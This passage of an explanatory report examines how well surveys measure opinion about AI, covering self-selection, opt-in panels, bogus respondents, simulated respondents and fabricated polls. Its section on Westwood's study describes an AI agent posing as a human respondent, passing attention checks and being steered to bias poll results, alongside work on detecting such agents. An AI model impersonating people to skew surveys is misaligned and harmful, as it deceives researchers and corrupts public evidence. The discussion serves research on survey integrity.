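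*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 answers estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than one with 2,700. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 34 German surveys missed the vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59 by a median of 9.8 percentage points. Of the 29 surveys with errors larger than chance would explain, 24 overestimated the rate.

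### Whether relationships survive self-selection

Many people run online surveys to learn how two things are related, such as whether illustrators who use AI tools keep more of their clients, rather than how common an opinion is. The blogger Scott Alexander defended surveys of this kind in *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He agrees that selection is disastrous for a poll that asks what share of Americans own a smartphone, but thinks it is much less of a problem for correlations. He points out that professional scientists routinely study psychology undergraduates or people who answered a flyer offering $10. He argues that if bananas made students cleverer through some effect of potassium, they would probably do the same for other people.

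Alexander gives an example where this fails. Family income might be unrelated to obesity among students at a good college, who are mostly well off and eat in the same cafeteria. Poorer people are more often obese across the United States, but thinner across the world. The relationship in that example really does differ between groups. A worse problem is that self-selection can create a relationship that exists in no group.

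Suppose a trade magazine runs an open poll on AI among 4,000 illustrators. Half have lost a client to an image generator and half pay for an AI tool. The two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations contains 1,000 illustrators. Of those with at least one of these experiences, 10% respond because they have something to report, while only 1% of those with neither respond because they find the subject dull. The magazine gets 100 responses from each of the three groups with something to report and 10 from the group without.

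Among the 200 respondents who pay for an AI tool, 100 have lost a client, or 50%. Among the 110 who don't pay, 100 have lost one, or 91%. A reader would probably conclude that buying a tool protects an illustrator's commissions, although it makes no difference. The gap appears because illustrators who had neither lost a client nor paid for a tool had little reason to answer, so nearly all the respondents who hadn't lost a client (100 of 110) pay for a tool. Statisticians call this collider bias.

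Whether the relationship between the two traits is preserved among respondents depends on how the traits together affect who answers. The table shows the same 4,000 illustrators under four sets of response rates. Each set lists the rates for illustrators with neither trait, those who only lost a client, those who only pay for a tool, and those with both traits, in that order.

| Response rates | Pay for a tool, among those who lost a client | Pay for a tool, among those who didn't | Lost a client, among all respondents |
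| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1%, 10%, 1%, 10% | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 1%, 3%, 3%, 9% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 91% | 65% |

The second and third rows support Alexander. The poll greatly overstates how many illustrators have lost a client, yet correctly shows that losing a client and paying for a tool are unrelated. This happens whenever one trait multiplies the chance of answering by the same factor whether or not people have the other trait. In the last row, either trait is enough to make someone answer, and the poll gets the relationship more wrong than the level. The level is off by 15 points, while the poll shows a 41-point difference where none exists. This case is plausible for AI, since both enthusiasm and grievance are good reasons to fill in a form.

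His advice to think hard about the mechanism is therefore sound, but the mechanism has to include people's reasons for answering. Bradley and colleagues are stricter and say researchers who use an unrepresentative survey must themselves justify trusting the relationships in it.

Evidence from a real open poll falls between the two positions. In *Putting a Questionnaire on the Web is not Enough* (2006), Faas and Schoen compared three surveys from the 2002 German federal election. The first used face-to-face interviews with a random sample, which included 507 internet users. The second covered 598 members of an online panel who had been recruited through random-sample surveys. The third was an online questionnaire about the election that anyone could fill in, and 34,098 people did.

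Party members made up 7% of internet users in each of the two smaller surveys and 23% in the open poll. Weighting the open poll by sex, age and education left the figure at 23%. The open poll also showed stronger relationships between political views, and weighting again made little difference. The correlation between people's position on a left–right scale and their rating of the conservative CDU was 0.49 in the face-to-face survey, 0.43 in the panel and 0.62 in the open poll. For the left-wing PDS, the figures were −0.28, −0.31 and −0.51.

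Faas and Schoen had expected this, because people deeply involved in politics have more consistent views and take sides more firmly. They judged the relationships less distorted than the levels, which is roughly what Alexander would predict. All 11 correlations they reported had the same sign in every survey. But the open poll made German internet users look more sharply divided than they were. An open poll about AI could do the same if it mainly attracts people who follow the subject closely. An official who relied on it might then give up on a compromise that most people would have accepted.

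### Anthropic's interviews with its users

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran a much larger survey. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). A version of Claude, which the company had first tried out on 1,250 professionals, conducted the interviews. It asked everyone the same set questions in the same order, with follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories.

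Respondents described what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Their answers included doing better work (19%), personal growth or wellbeing (14%) and managing their lives (14%). Most (81%) said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. Unreliable answers were the most common worry (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). Overall, 67% viewed AI positively, and at least 60% did in every country shown.

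Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Its follow-up report, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), adds that the study covers only personal accounts whose owners chose to respond, so it leaves out people who use Claude only through an employer. It also notes that Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks and may have got some wrong.

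The study's percentages describe the people who took part and are not reliable estimates for all Claude users, let alone for the public. The standard formula would give the 67% a margin of error of 0.3 points. But if 10 million people had seen the invitation and ρ were 0.02, as in the invented chatbot poll, the true error would be about 10 points. Both of those numbers are assumptions, but they show that a very large sample can still have a large error. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* nevertheless took the 81% as a sign that AI comes closer to meeting people's wishes than public debate implies. Many people for whom AI did nothing useful will have stopped using Claude before December, so they had little chance to report that.

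Anthropic's claim that people don't fall into optimistic and pessimistic camps is also weaker than it looks. The interviewer asked each person for a hope and then how AI might go against it, so most people were bound to mention both. People who refuse to use AI on principle would make up much of a pessimistic camp, but they rarely have a Claude account, so probably few were interviewed. Among participants, those who discussed a benefit were more likely than others to discuss the matching harm. This held for every pair Anthropic examined, though the link was weakest for money and work.

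The findings about emotional support are more convincing. About 16% of respondents discussed AI as a source of support, 12% discussed becoming dependent on it and 22% discussed at least one of the two. So about 6% discussed both, compared with the 2% or so expected if the subjects were unrelated. Talkative people mention more of everything, which would increase the overlap between any two subjects. But Anthropic points out that the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the expected level across the five pairs of benefits and harms it examined, and it was highest for emotional support and dependence. Talkativeness alone would not obviously explain why that pair ranked highest. The kind of self-selection in the illustrators' poll would not explain it either, because it makes two traits look like opposites. However, people who feel torn about relying on a chatbot may have been especially keen to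 talk, so researchers should survey a random sample of users before anyone relies on the figure.

The study is most useful as a record of what some users want and fear. About 12% of respondents complained that AI is too restricted, and 11% that it is too agreeable or encourages delusions. If Claude sorted the transcripts correctly, roughly 9,000 people made each complaint, so a company can't dismiss either as the view of a few people, however many users didn't respond. But it can't tell which complaint is more common among its users, because self-selection could easily cause an error much larger than the one-point gap.

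Even if every user responded, a survey of users would still leave out people who don't use AI. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, including people who don't use AI. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Leaving out nonusers would matter less on other questions. For example, 74% of people who used AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of all respondents.

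The two studies can seem to contradict each other. In the interviews, Anthropic found that the more AI had sped up people's work, the more often they thought their own jobs were at risk, except for a worried group whom AI had slowed down. In the panel survey, the people who used AI most were less worried about job losses than those who didn't use it. Both patterns could be real. People who get the most from AI may see most clearly what it could replace, while people who avoid it may do so partly out of fear. A company that heard only from its users would see only the first pattern and could easily assume that fear of job losses grows with experience of AI.

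## Paid online panels, AI-written answers and simulated respondents

The YouGov panel that Anthropic used to reach people who don't use AI is opt-in, meaning its members signed up to answer surveys. Many pollsters use such panels because they are cheap. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) notes that random-sample panels cost significantly more but produce markedly better data. A large opt-in panel may also contain hundreds of illustrators, far more than a national random sample would.

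### How an opt-in panel works

Panel companies recruit through ads on social media and search engines and through websites that reward people for answering surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Some companies run a single panel, while others are marketplaces that supply respondents from many sources. Members earn a little money or another reward for each survey, such as the $1.25 paid for a five-minute survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026).

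The pollster usually sets quotas, such as a fixed number of women under 30, and the company stops admitting people from a group once its quota is full. Screening questions turn away people outside the target population. Trap questions, such as an instruction to pick "disagree", catch people who aren't reading. The pollster then weights the answers, much as Pew does.

Opt-in panels have one advantage over open polls because their members, like those on Pew's panel, usually join before they know that a survey will be about AI. This should keep Meng's correlation ρ smaller. But all the members use the internet and will answer surveys for a dollar or so, and weighting may not correct for that.

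Payment also gives people a reason to lie about who they are. Suppose a company wants to survey illustrators and screens 100,000 panel members, of whom 100 are illustrators. All 100 say so. If 1% of the other 99,900 guess whom the company wants and claim to be illustrators, the 999 impostors make up 91% of the sample. The company can make guessing harder by having people choose their occupation from a long list without revealing which one qualifies.

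### How bogus respondents inflate rare answers

In an opt-in poll of Americans from December 2023, 20% of respondents under 30 endorsed the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". A month later Pew put that statement to its random-sample panel, and only 3% of the under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group (Pew Research Center, *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024).

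Pew attributes this to the many "bogus respondents" in the opt-in poll, who click through surveys with as little effort as possible to collect the reward and often say yes whatever the question. In an opt-in survey that Pew ran in February 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic. The true share is practically zero. Pew suspects that some bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions.

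These respondents do the most damage to estimates of rare things. If they make up a share b of the sample, a share y of them say yes, and the true share among sincere respondents is t, then

reported share = (1 − b) × t + b × y.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 young adults whether a chatbot's advice has ever seriously harmed them and whether they are worried about AI. Suppose also that 100 of the respondents are bogus, and that 80 of those 100 say yes to each question.

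| | Seriously harmed | Worried about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True share | 2% | 52% |
| Yes answers from 900 sincere respondents | 18 | 468 |
| Yes answers from 100 bogus respondents | 80 | 80 |
| Reported share | 9.8% | 54.8% |

The poll overstates worry by less than 3 points but makes serious harm look five times as common as it is. Of the 98 reports of harm, 80 are bogus, so a researcher who followed them up to learn what went wrong would mostly interview people who hadn't read the question.

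The same arithmetic roughly accounts for the Holocaust result. If all bogus respondents agreed with the statement, they would have to make up about 18% of the young respondents for a true 3% to appear as 20%. Pew found a similar share when it tested three opt-in samples in 2021. In those samples, 15% of respondents under 30 said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions about themselves, on subjects from smoking to workers' compensation, which almost nobody could do truthfully.

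Bogus respondents could explain only part of another gap between the two Holocaust polls. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's poll. If 18% of the opt-in sample were bogus, they could raise the figure from 23% to at most 37%, so the young people in the two samples probably differed in other ways too.

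### Average error in opt-in and random samples

In 2021, Pew compared the three opt-in samples with three random-sample panels, using about 5,000 adults from each. Pew checked their answers against 28 benchmarks from government sources, on subjects such as voting, health and work. The figures for young and Hispanic adults use only the 25 benchmarks available for those groups.

| | Opt-in samples | Random-sample panels |
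| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, all adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Average error, adults under 30 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, all adults | 8% | 1% to 2% |

Pew weighted all six samples the same way, so weighting doesn't explain the difference. The figures for young adults should worry the official drafting chatbot guidance for them. In Pew's February survey, the share of young adults who said chatbots help their creativity was only 5 points higher than the share who said chatbots hurt it, and an 11-point error could easily reverse that order.

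Opt-in samples estimated 2020 voter turnout more accurately. All three random-sample panels overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, because people who take part in civic life are also more willing to answer surveys. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point, and the other was 3 points too high. Opt-in polls also predicted the 2020 presidential vote more accurately. The survey company Verasight cites an analysis of 355 pre-election surveys in which all 81 random-sample polls overestimated Joe Biden's share.

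In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (Sides, 2024), the political scientist John Sides uses the 2020 result to argue that the Holocaust question doesn't discredit every opt-in poll. He notes that YouGov, which ran the poll containing that question, is one of the better companies of its kind, and that the effect of a survey's method varies by topic and subgroup. He is right, but elections are a favourable case for opt-in polls. The vote is usually close to evenly split, so bogus respondents who pick a candidate at random do little harm, and pollsters can weight by how people voted last time. They have no equally good benchmark for views on AI. An opt-in poll may be adequate for showing that worry about AI is common, but it is a poor way to measure how common rare harms are or to describe young adults.

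*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested trap questions, a commercial prescreening system and matching to voter records on 11,114 opt-in respondents. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method did so reliably. Matching to voter records increased the error because it threw out genuine respondents.

### Westwood's AI respondent

Trap questions catch people who aren't paying attention, but a language model reads every question and can pass them easily. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task without human help, and had it pose as a person and complete surveys. For each survey, the agent adopted an invented identity with an age, education, income and party, and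 kept its answers consistent with that identity and with one another. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%.

Westwood's AI agent completed a survey for about five cents in model fees, while a typical survey might pay a respondent $1.50. Fraudsters therefore have a motive to use such agents even if they don't care about the results, and the agents' answers could still bias a poll. With no instruction to favour either side, Westwood's agent chose the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 by 56% to 38%, although the identities it took on were split almost evenly between the parties.

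AI-written answers could distort a poll much more if someone wanted to bias it. When Westwood told the agent to favour one party, nearly all its answers about candidates did so. It still reported its assigned party, so weighting by party wouldn't have corrected the bias. He calculated that 10 to 52 such answers would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. At five cents each, they would have cost $0.50 to $2.60.

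Those totals leave out the difficulty of getting into the poll. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create panel accounts and the panel would then have to select them. Suppose a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of a million. To have 30 fake respondents among them, an attacker would need about 19,000 fake accounts, or somewhat fewer if the fakes answered invitations more often than people do. Polls that admit anyone who clicks on an advertisement are much more exposed. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit from randomly selected addresses are probably immune.

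The number of fake answers needed to reverse a result also depends on how close it is. In a poll of 1,600 people, a candidate with a 1-point lead is ahead by 16 people, so 17 fake answers for the opponent would reverse the order. Opinion on AI is often less evenly divided. If a poll of the same size matched Pew's June result, with 52% mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, reversing the order would take nearly 700 fake answers. Adding 30 would move the 52% by only about a point. But 30 fake answers that all reported a rare experience could raise its share from 1% to almost 3%.

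AI agents can also exaggerate effects in experiments that compare how people react to different messages. Westwood gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country if it isn't a democracy. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis, and the effect in its answers was 22 percentage points larger than in the original study. Agents in a survey that tested arguments for and against AI regulation might likewise make an argument look far more persuasive than it is.

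### The reply to Westwood

The study won a prize from its journal, *PNAS* (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that he overstates the threat and fails to distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that stay on a panel undetected with no human involved. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey. To remain on a well-run panel, it would also need a believable account history and would have to get past the checks that companies run on devices and on behaviour across surveys.

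Westwood's account of his method supports this objection. To save time, he generated the answers for his main experiments without running the part of the system that fills in a live survey page. The pass rate therefore measures how well the model answers questions, and gives little evidence of whether a panel company would catch it. The reply's claim that Westwood withheld his code is less fair, because he published the code that generates and analyses the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey.

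*PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company. The reply's distinction is still useful because each problem needs a different remedy and some are much more common than others.

### How much AI is already in survey panels

Researchers have tried to measure two of these problems. Xu and Malkin looked for people who had a chatbot write their answers, as did *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026). Both relied mainly on recording what participants typed or pasted. Other researchers looked for AI agents. Andrew Gordon of Prolific led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different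 tests, and the panel company CloudResearch reported on its own traffic in *The Bots Have Arrived*.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using a chatbot for written answers | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | People whose written answers came from AI or another outside source | About 9% of 928 people on Prolific |
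| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Agents, on 10 platforms | 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* | Participants who failed AI tests, on seven platforms | 6% to 41%, depending on the platform |
| CloudResearch | Agents, on its own platforms | Under 0.1% of traffic |

The estimates of chatbot use on Prolific agree fairly well, but they come from the summer of 2025, and Xu and Malkin had only about 50 people in each version of their survey. The estimates also concern written answers, while most opinion polls consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, where a chatbot saves little effort.

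The estimates for agents conflict. Gordon's team used a detector made by Prolific, which funded the study. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can check the detector. The trial used four commercial chatbots and an agent built by Prolific, so it can't show how well the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

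Depending on the platform, 6% to 41% of online participants failed the tests, but the tests also wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took them in person. If the error rate was the same online, about 4% of participants on the best platform failed for some other reason. Some of those were probably agents. Others may have been people who pasted in a chatbot's answers, which people are unlikely to do in front of a researcher. The 41% could therefore overstate the number of agents by a lot.

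AI agents are hard to detect from their behaviour. A research team warned in 2026 that response times in one of its datasets suggested bots on Prolific, then conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that a critic had shown this evidence to be insufficient.

AI agents were probably rare on carefully managed panels in early 2026, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for the whole industry. The figures will also go out of date quickly, since CloudResearch had reported finding no agents only a few months earlier.

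For now, human respondents are a bigger problem than AI. Gordon's team found that panels which recruit and manage their own members gave better data than marketplaces, and that this difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot use. These panels charge more per answer but were the cheapest per answer of acceptable quality. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation that traced some apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and answered American surveys for the money.

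### Simulated respondents

Some companies and researchers replace all survey respondents with a language model. They prompt it to answer as a person of a given description would, for example a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions. The result is a prediction of what a survey of real people would find, and its users need to know how accurate it is.

Early results were mixed. In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT answer as each of 7,530 people in a long-running US election study. The model's average ratings of political and social groups were fairly close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than the real answers. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were also more hostile to the other side than real ones, often by 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, so the simulation overstated how polarized the country was. The same prompt also gave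 different results in April and July because OpenAI had updated the model.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the problem remains. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports Pew's test of "digital twins", simulated respondents that each copy the profile of a real person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

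*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than a crude guess that every group matches the survey's average. On Pew's June question about concern, for example, guessing the overall 52% for every age group would miss adults under 30 by 3 points and those aged 50 to 64 by 5. A model that predicted 70% and 40% for these two groups would correctly show young adults as more concerned but miss by 15 and 7 points.

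Ratto found that the models widened the differences between groups on some topics and narrowed them on others, and that they rarely identified which groups differ most. A user therefore can't correct the results by shrinking every gap by a fixed amount. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Consistent results don't prove accuracy either. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both people and simulated respondents. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at matching the people's answers.

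Simulations did better at predicting elections, but they were still less accurate than real polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that they missed the margin in 14 races by a typical 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls, on a measure that gives large misses more weight. Verasight sells real surveys, so it has an interest in the result. The gap is fairly small, but a model can learn a lot about how a state will vote from its past elections, and there is no such record for a new AI rule.

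### A simulated poll about data centres

Wu, Han and Ren propose using simulated respondents to learn early what a community might think of a planned data centre (*What AI Speaks for Your Community*, 2025). They simulated 1,000 residents of Taylor County, Texas, to match census figures, described a hypothetical project to them and asked 13 questions. They used three models and also simulated a county in Virginia, all for about $36.

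The results depended heavily on the model used. With OpenAI's GPT-5, 20% of the simulated residents of Taylor County answered that the economic effects would be positive, compared with 91% with Alibaba's Qwen. About 40% of the GPT-5 residents expressed distrust in the government to regulate the project, and almost none of the Qwen residents did. A developer could run several models and publish whichever result it preferred. Simulating more residents wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from the models.

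The proposal includes a remedy, which is to first ask some real people the same questions, measure how far the simulation missed, and use those errors to put a range around its later predictions. If the misses were often 20 points, the range would be about 20 points either way. Wu and colleagues lacked the money for this step. They say that simulated opinions may not substitute for residents' own voices, and they present the method as a way to start public discussion earlier. It could help a planner draft a questionnaire. For example, the simulated residents often raised water and electricity bills, which are sensible subjects to ask real residents about.

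Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue for firmer limits in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. They say officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or use simulations without accountability. Under their proposal, residents would help choose the scenarios and could formally contest the results, and whoever commissioned the simulation would not control the checks on its accuracy.

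These conditions would remove much of the cost advantage, since a planner who has gathered residents to design and check a simulation could ask them what they think. Simulations would still be useful for questions that people can't easily answer about themselves, such as how a crowd would behave in an evacuation. The case for accountability is strong even if models become much more accurate. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation enters the official record, later decision-makers may treat it as established fact despite its caveats.

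### Fabricated polls and disclosure

Polls can also be made up entirely, without a panel or a model. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published at least three election polls from three states and then admitted that it had invented them. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles had shared one that showed her about 12 points ahead. *The New York Times* and the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne had left the polls out of their databases because the firm gave too little information about its methods and didn't answer their questions.

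That check failed two months later, in October, when a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it too had fabricated data. Both organisations had already included its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that FiftyPlusOne caught the fabrication by examining raw data the firm had shared. By then, AI products had used the firm's polls in answers about 15 midterm races. An official who asks a chatbot what the public thinks of AI could receive invented figures in the same way.

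Anyone planning to rely on a poll about AI can first ask who ran it, when, and what the exact questions were. If the sample is opt-in, they should also ask which panels the respondents came from, how the company verified their identities and how many people it removed. Westwood recommends asking how many surveys each member may take, because people who answer surveys all day have the most to gain from automating them. The pollster should say whether any of the answers came from a model. A dishonest firm can lie about all of this, so anyone using the poll for an important decision should also have someone examine the individual responses.

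## Random-sample surveys of the public since 2021

Random recruitment keeps most bogus respondents out of a survey. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 that asked random samples of Americans about AI. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers. Pew, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and the polling company Ipsos each questioned members of a standing panel that recruits at random, mostly by post. The samples ranged from 1,320 to 3,488 adults.

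The five pollsters asked different questions, but in every survey more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Gallup asked whether AI does more harm or more good, and Quinnipiac asked the same about people's own day-to-day lives. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country, and Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society.

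Strong feelings about AI are also mostly negative, which Pew's question can't show. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of adults were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which covers an earlier survey than the one Roser used, found that 22% expected a very negative impact over the next ten years and 7% a very positive one.

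All five surveys could share an error, for example if people who dislike AI are more willing to answer questions about it. But only a very large error would reverse the result. In Quinnipiac's survey, the share of people who answered "harm" exceeded the share who answered "good" by 21 points, whereas the 2024 election polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 2.7 points.

### How a middle answer changes the result

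The surveys agree much less on how far unfavourable answers outnumber favourable ones. The ratio was more than five to one in Pew's survey but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options the surveys gave people with mixed feelings. The table below also uses figures from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), in which respondents said whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years.

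| Survey | Middle answer offered | Chose it | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable, among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Equal harm and good | 52% | 9% | 39% | 81% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Equally concerned and excited | 37% | 9% | 52% | 85% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Equally positive and negative | 32% | 17% | 42% | 71% |
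| NORC, November 2025 | Not much difference | 9% | 37% | 54% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | None | – | 34% | 55% | 62% |

NORC offered a middle answer, "not much difference", but it suits someone who expects AI to change little. A person who expects AI to both cure diseases and destroy jobs still has to choose a positive or negative answer. NORC's results are similar to Quinnipiac's.

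People who take the middle answer may lean slightly towards AI when they have to choose. Quinnipiac's favourable share is 25 points higher than Gallup's, while its unfavourable share is only 16 points higher. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and used live interviewers. A better test would randomly split one sample in half and give each half different answer options. Still, an official shouldn't read Pew's 52% and 9% as five opponents of AI for every supporter, since more than a third of adults chose neither side.

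Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both.

Opinion also depends on what the AI is for. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while 27% expected more good. For health care, the split was 45% to 43%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expected a positive impact on medical research, compared with 17% for mental health. A health regulator who relied on a general question about AI would underestimate support for using it in medicine.

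### Why Pew and Gallup show different trends

Pew has the longest of these series. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Roser notes that there are now more than five concerned people for every excited one, up from about two in 2021. Pew changed its wording after 2021, but that explains little of the increase, because McClain and Park's figures for December 2022, the first with the present wording, give a ratio of only 2.5 to one.

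In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup describes this as two years of improving attitudes followed by a cooling. Pew's figure fell by only 2 points between 2023 and 2025.

Both trends can be right, because a person can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited. If we assume for simplicity that everyone who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good would also have told Pew they were more concerned, then the rest of Pew's concerned group must see at least as much good as harm.

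| Year | More harm than good (Gallup) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned, but see at least as much good as harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 40% | 52% | 12% |
| 2025 | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 13% |

On this reading, some Americans came to judge AI less harshly between 2023 and 2025 but kept worrying about it, and by 2026 that change had largely reversed. The two pollsters surveyed different people, so the last column only illustrates how the trends could fit together.

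Because Pew's question doesn't measure strength of feeling, it would also miss any increase in concern among people who were already concerned in 2023. Answers to more specific questions did change. McClain and Park report that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and Quinnipiac's rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026.

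Answers to Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life moved in the same direction. The share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. So the rise in negative answers may have come more from people who previously had no opinion than from people who had expected more good.

In Gallup's surveys, opinion shifted most among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew's independent surveys found a similar rise in concern among young adults.

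### How the party gap reversed

The parties have also moved in opposite directions while Pew's total has held steady. The 2021 gap in the table comes from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), the 2023 and 2025 figures from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Roser. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

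| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | About 46% | Republicans higher by about 15 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans higher by 13 points |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Level |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats higher by 7 points |

Concern about AI rose in both parties until 2023. It then fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, so the overall level barely changed. A company that assumed in 2023 that concern about AI was a conservative attitude would have been wrong three years later.

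Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that in 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains some of this shift. Democrats' distrust doesn't extend to all regulators, since in March 2025, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the US.

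Views of companies also changed. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. Democrats may have become more doubtful because they associate AI companies with the Trump administration, but these surveys don't test that.

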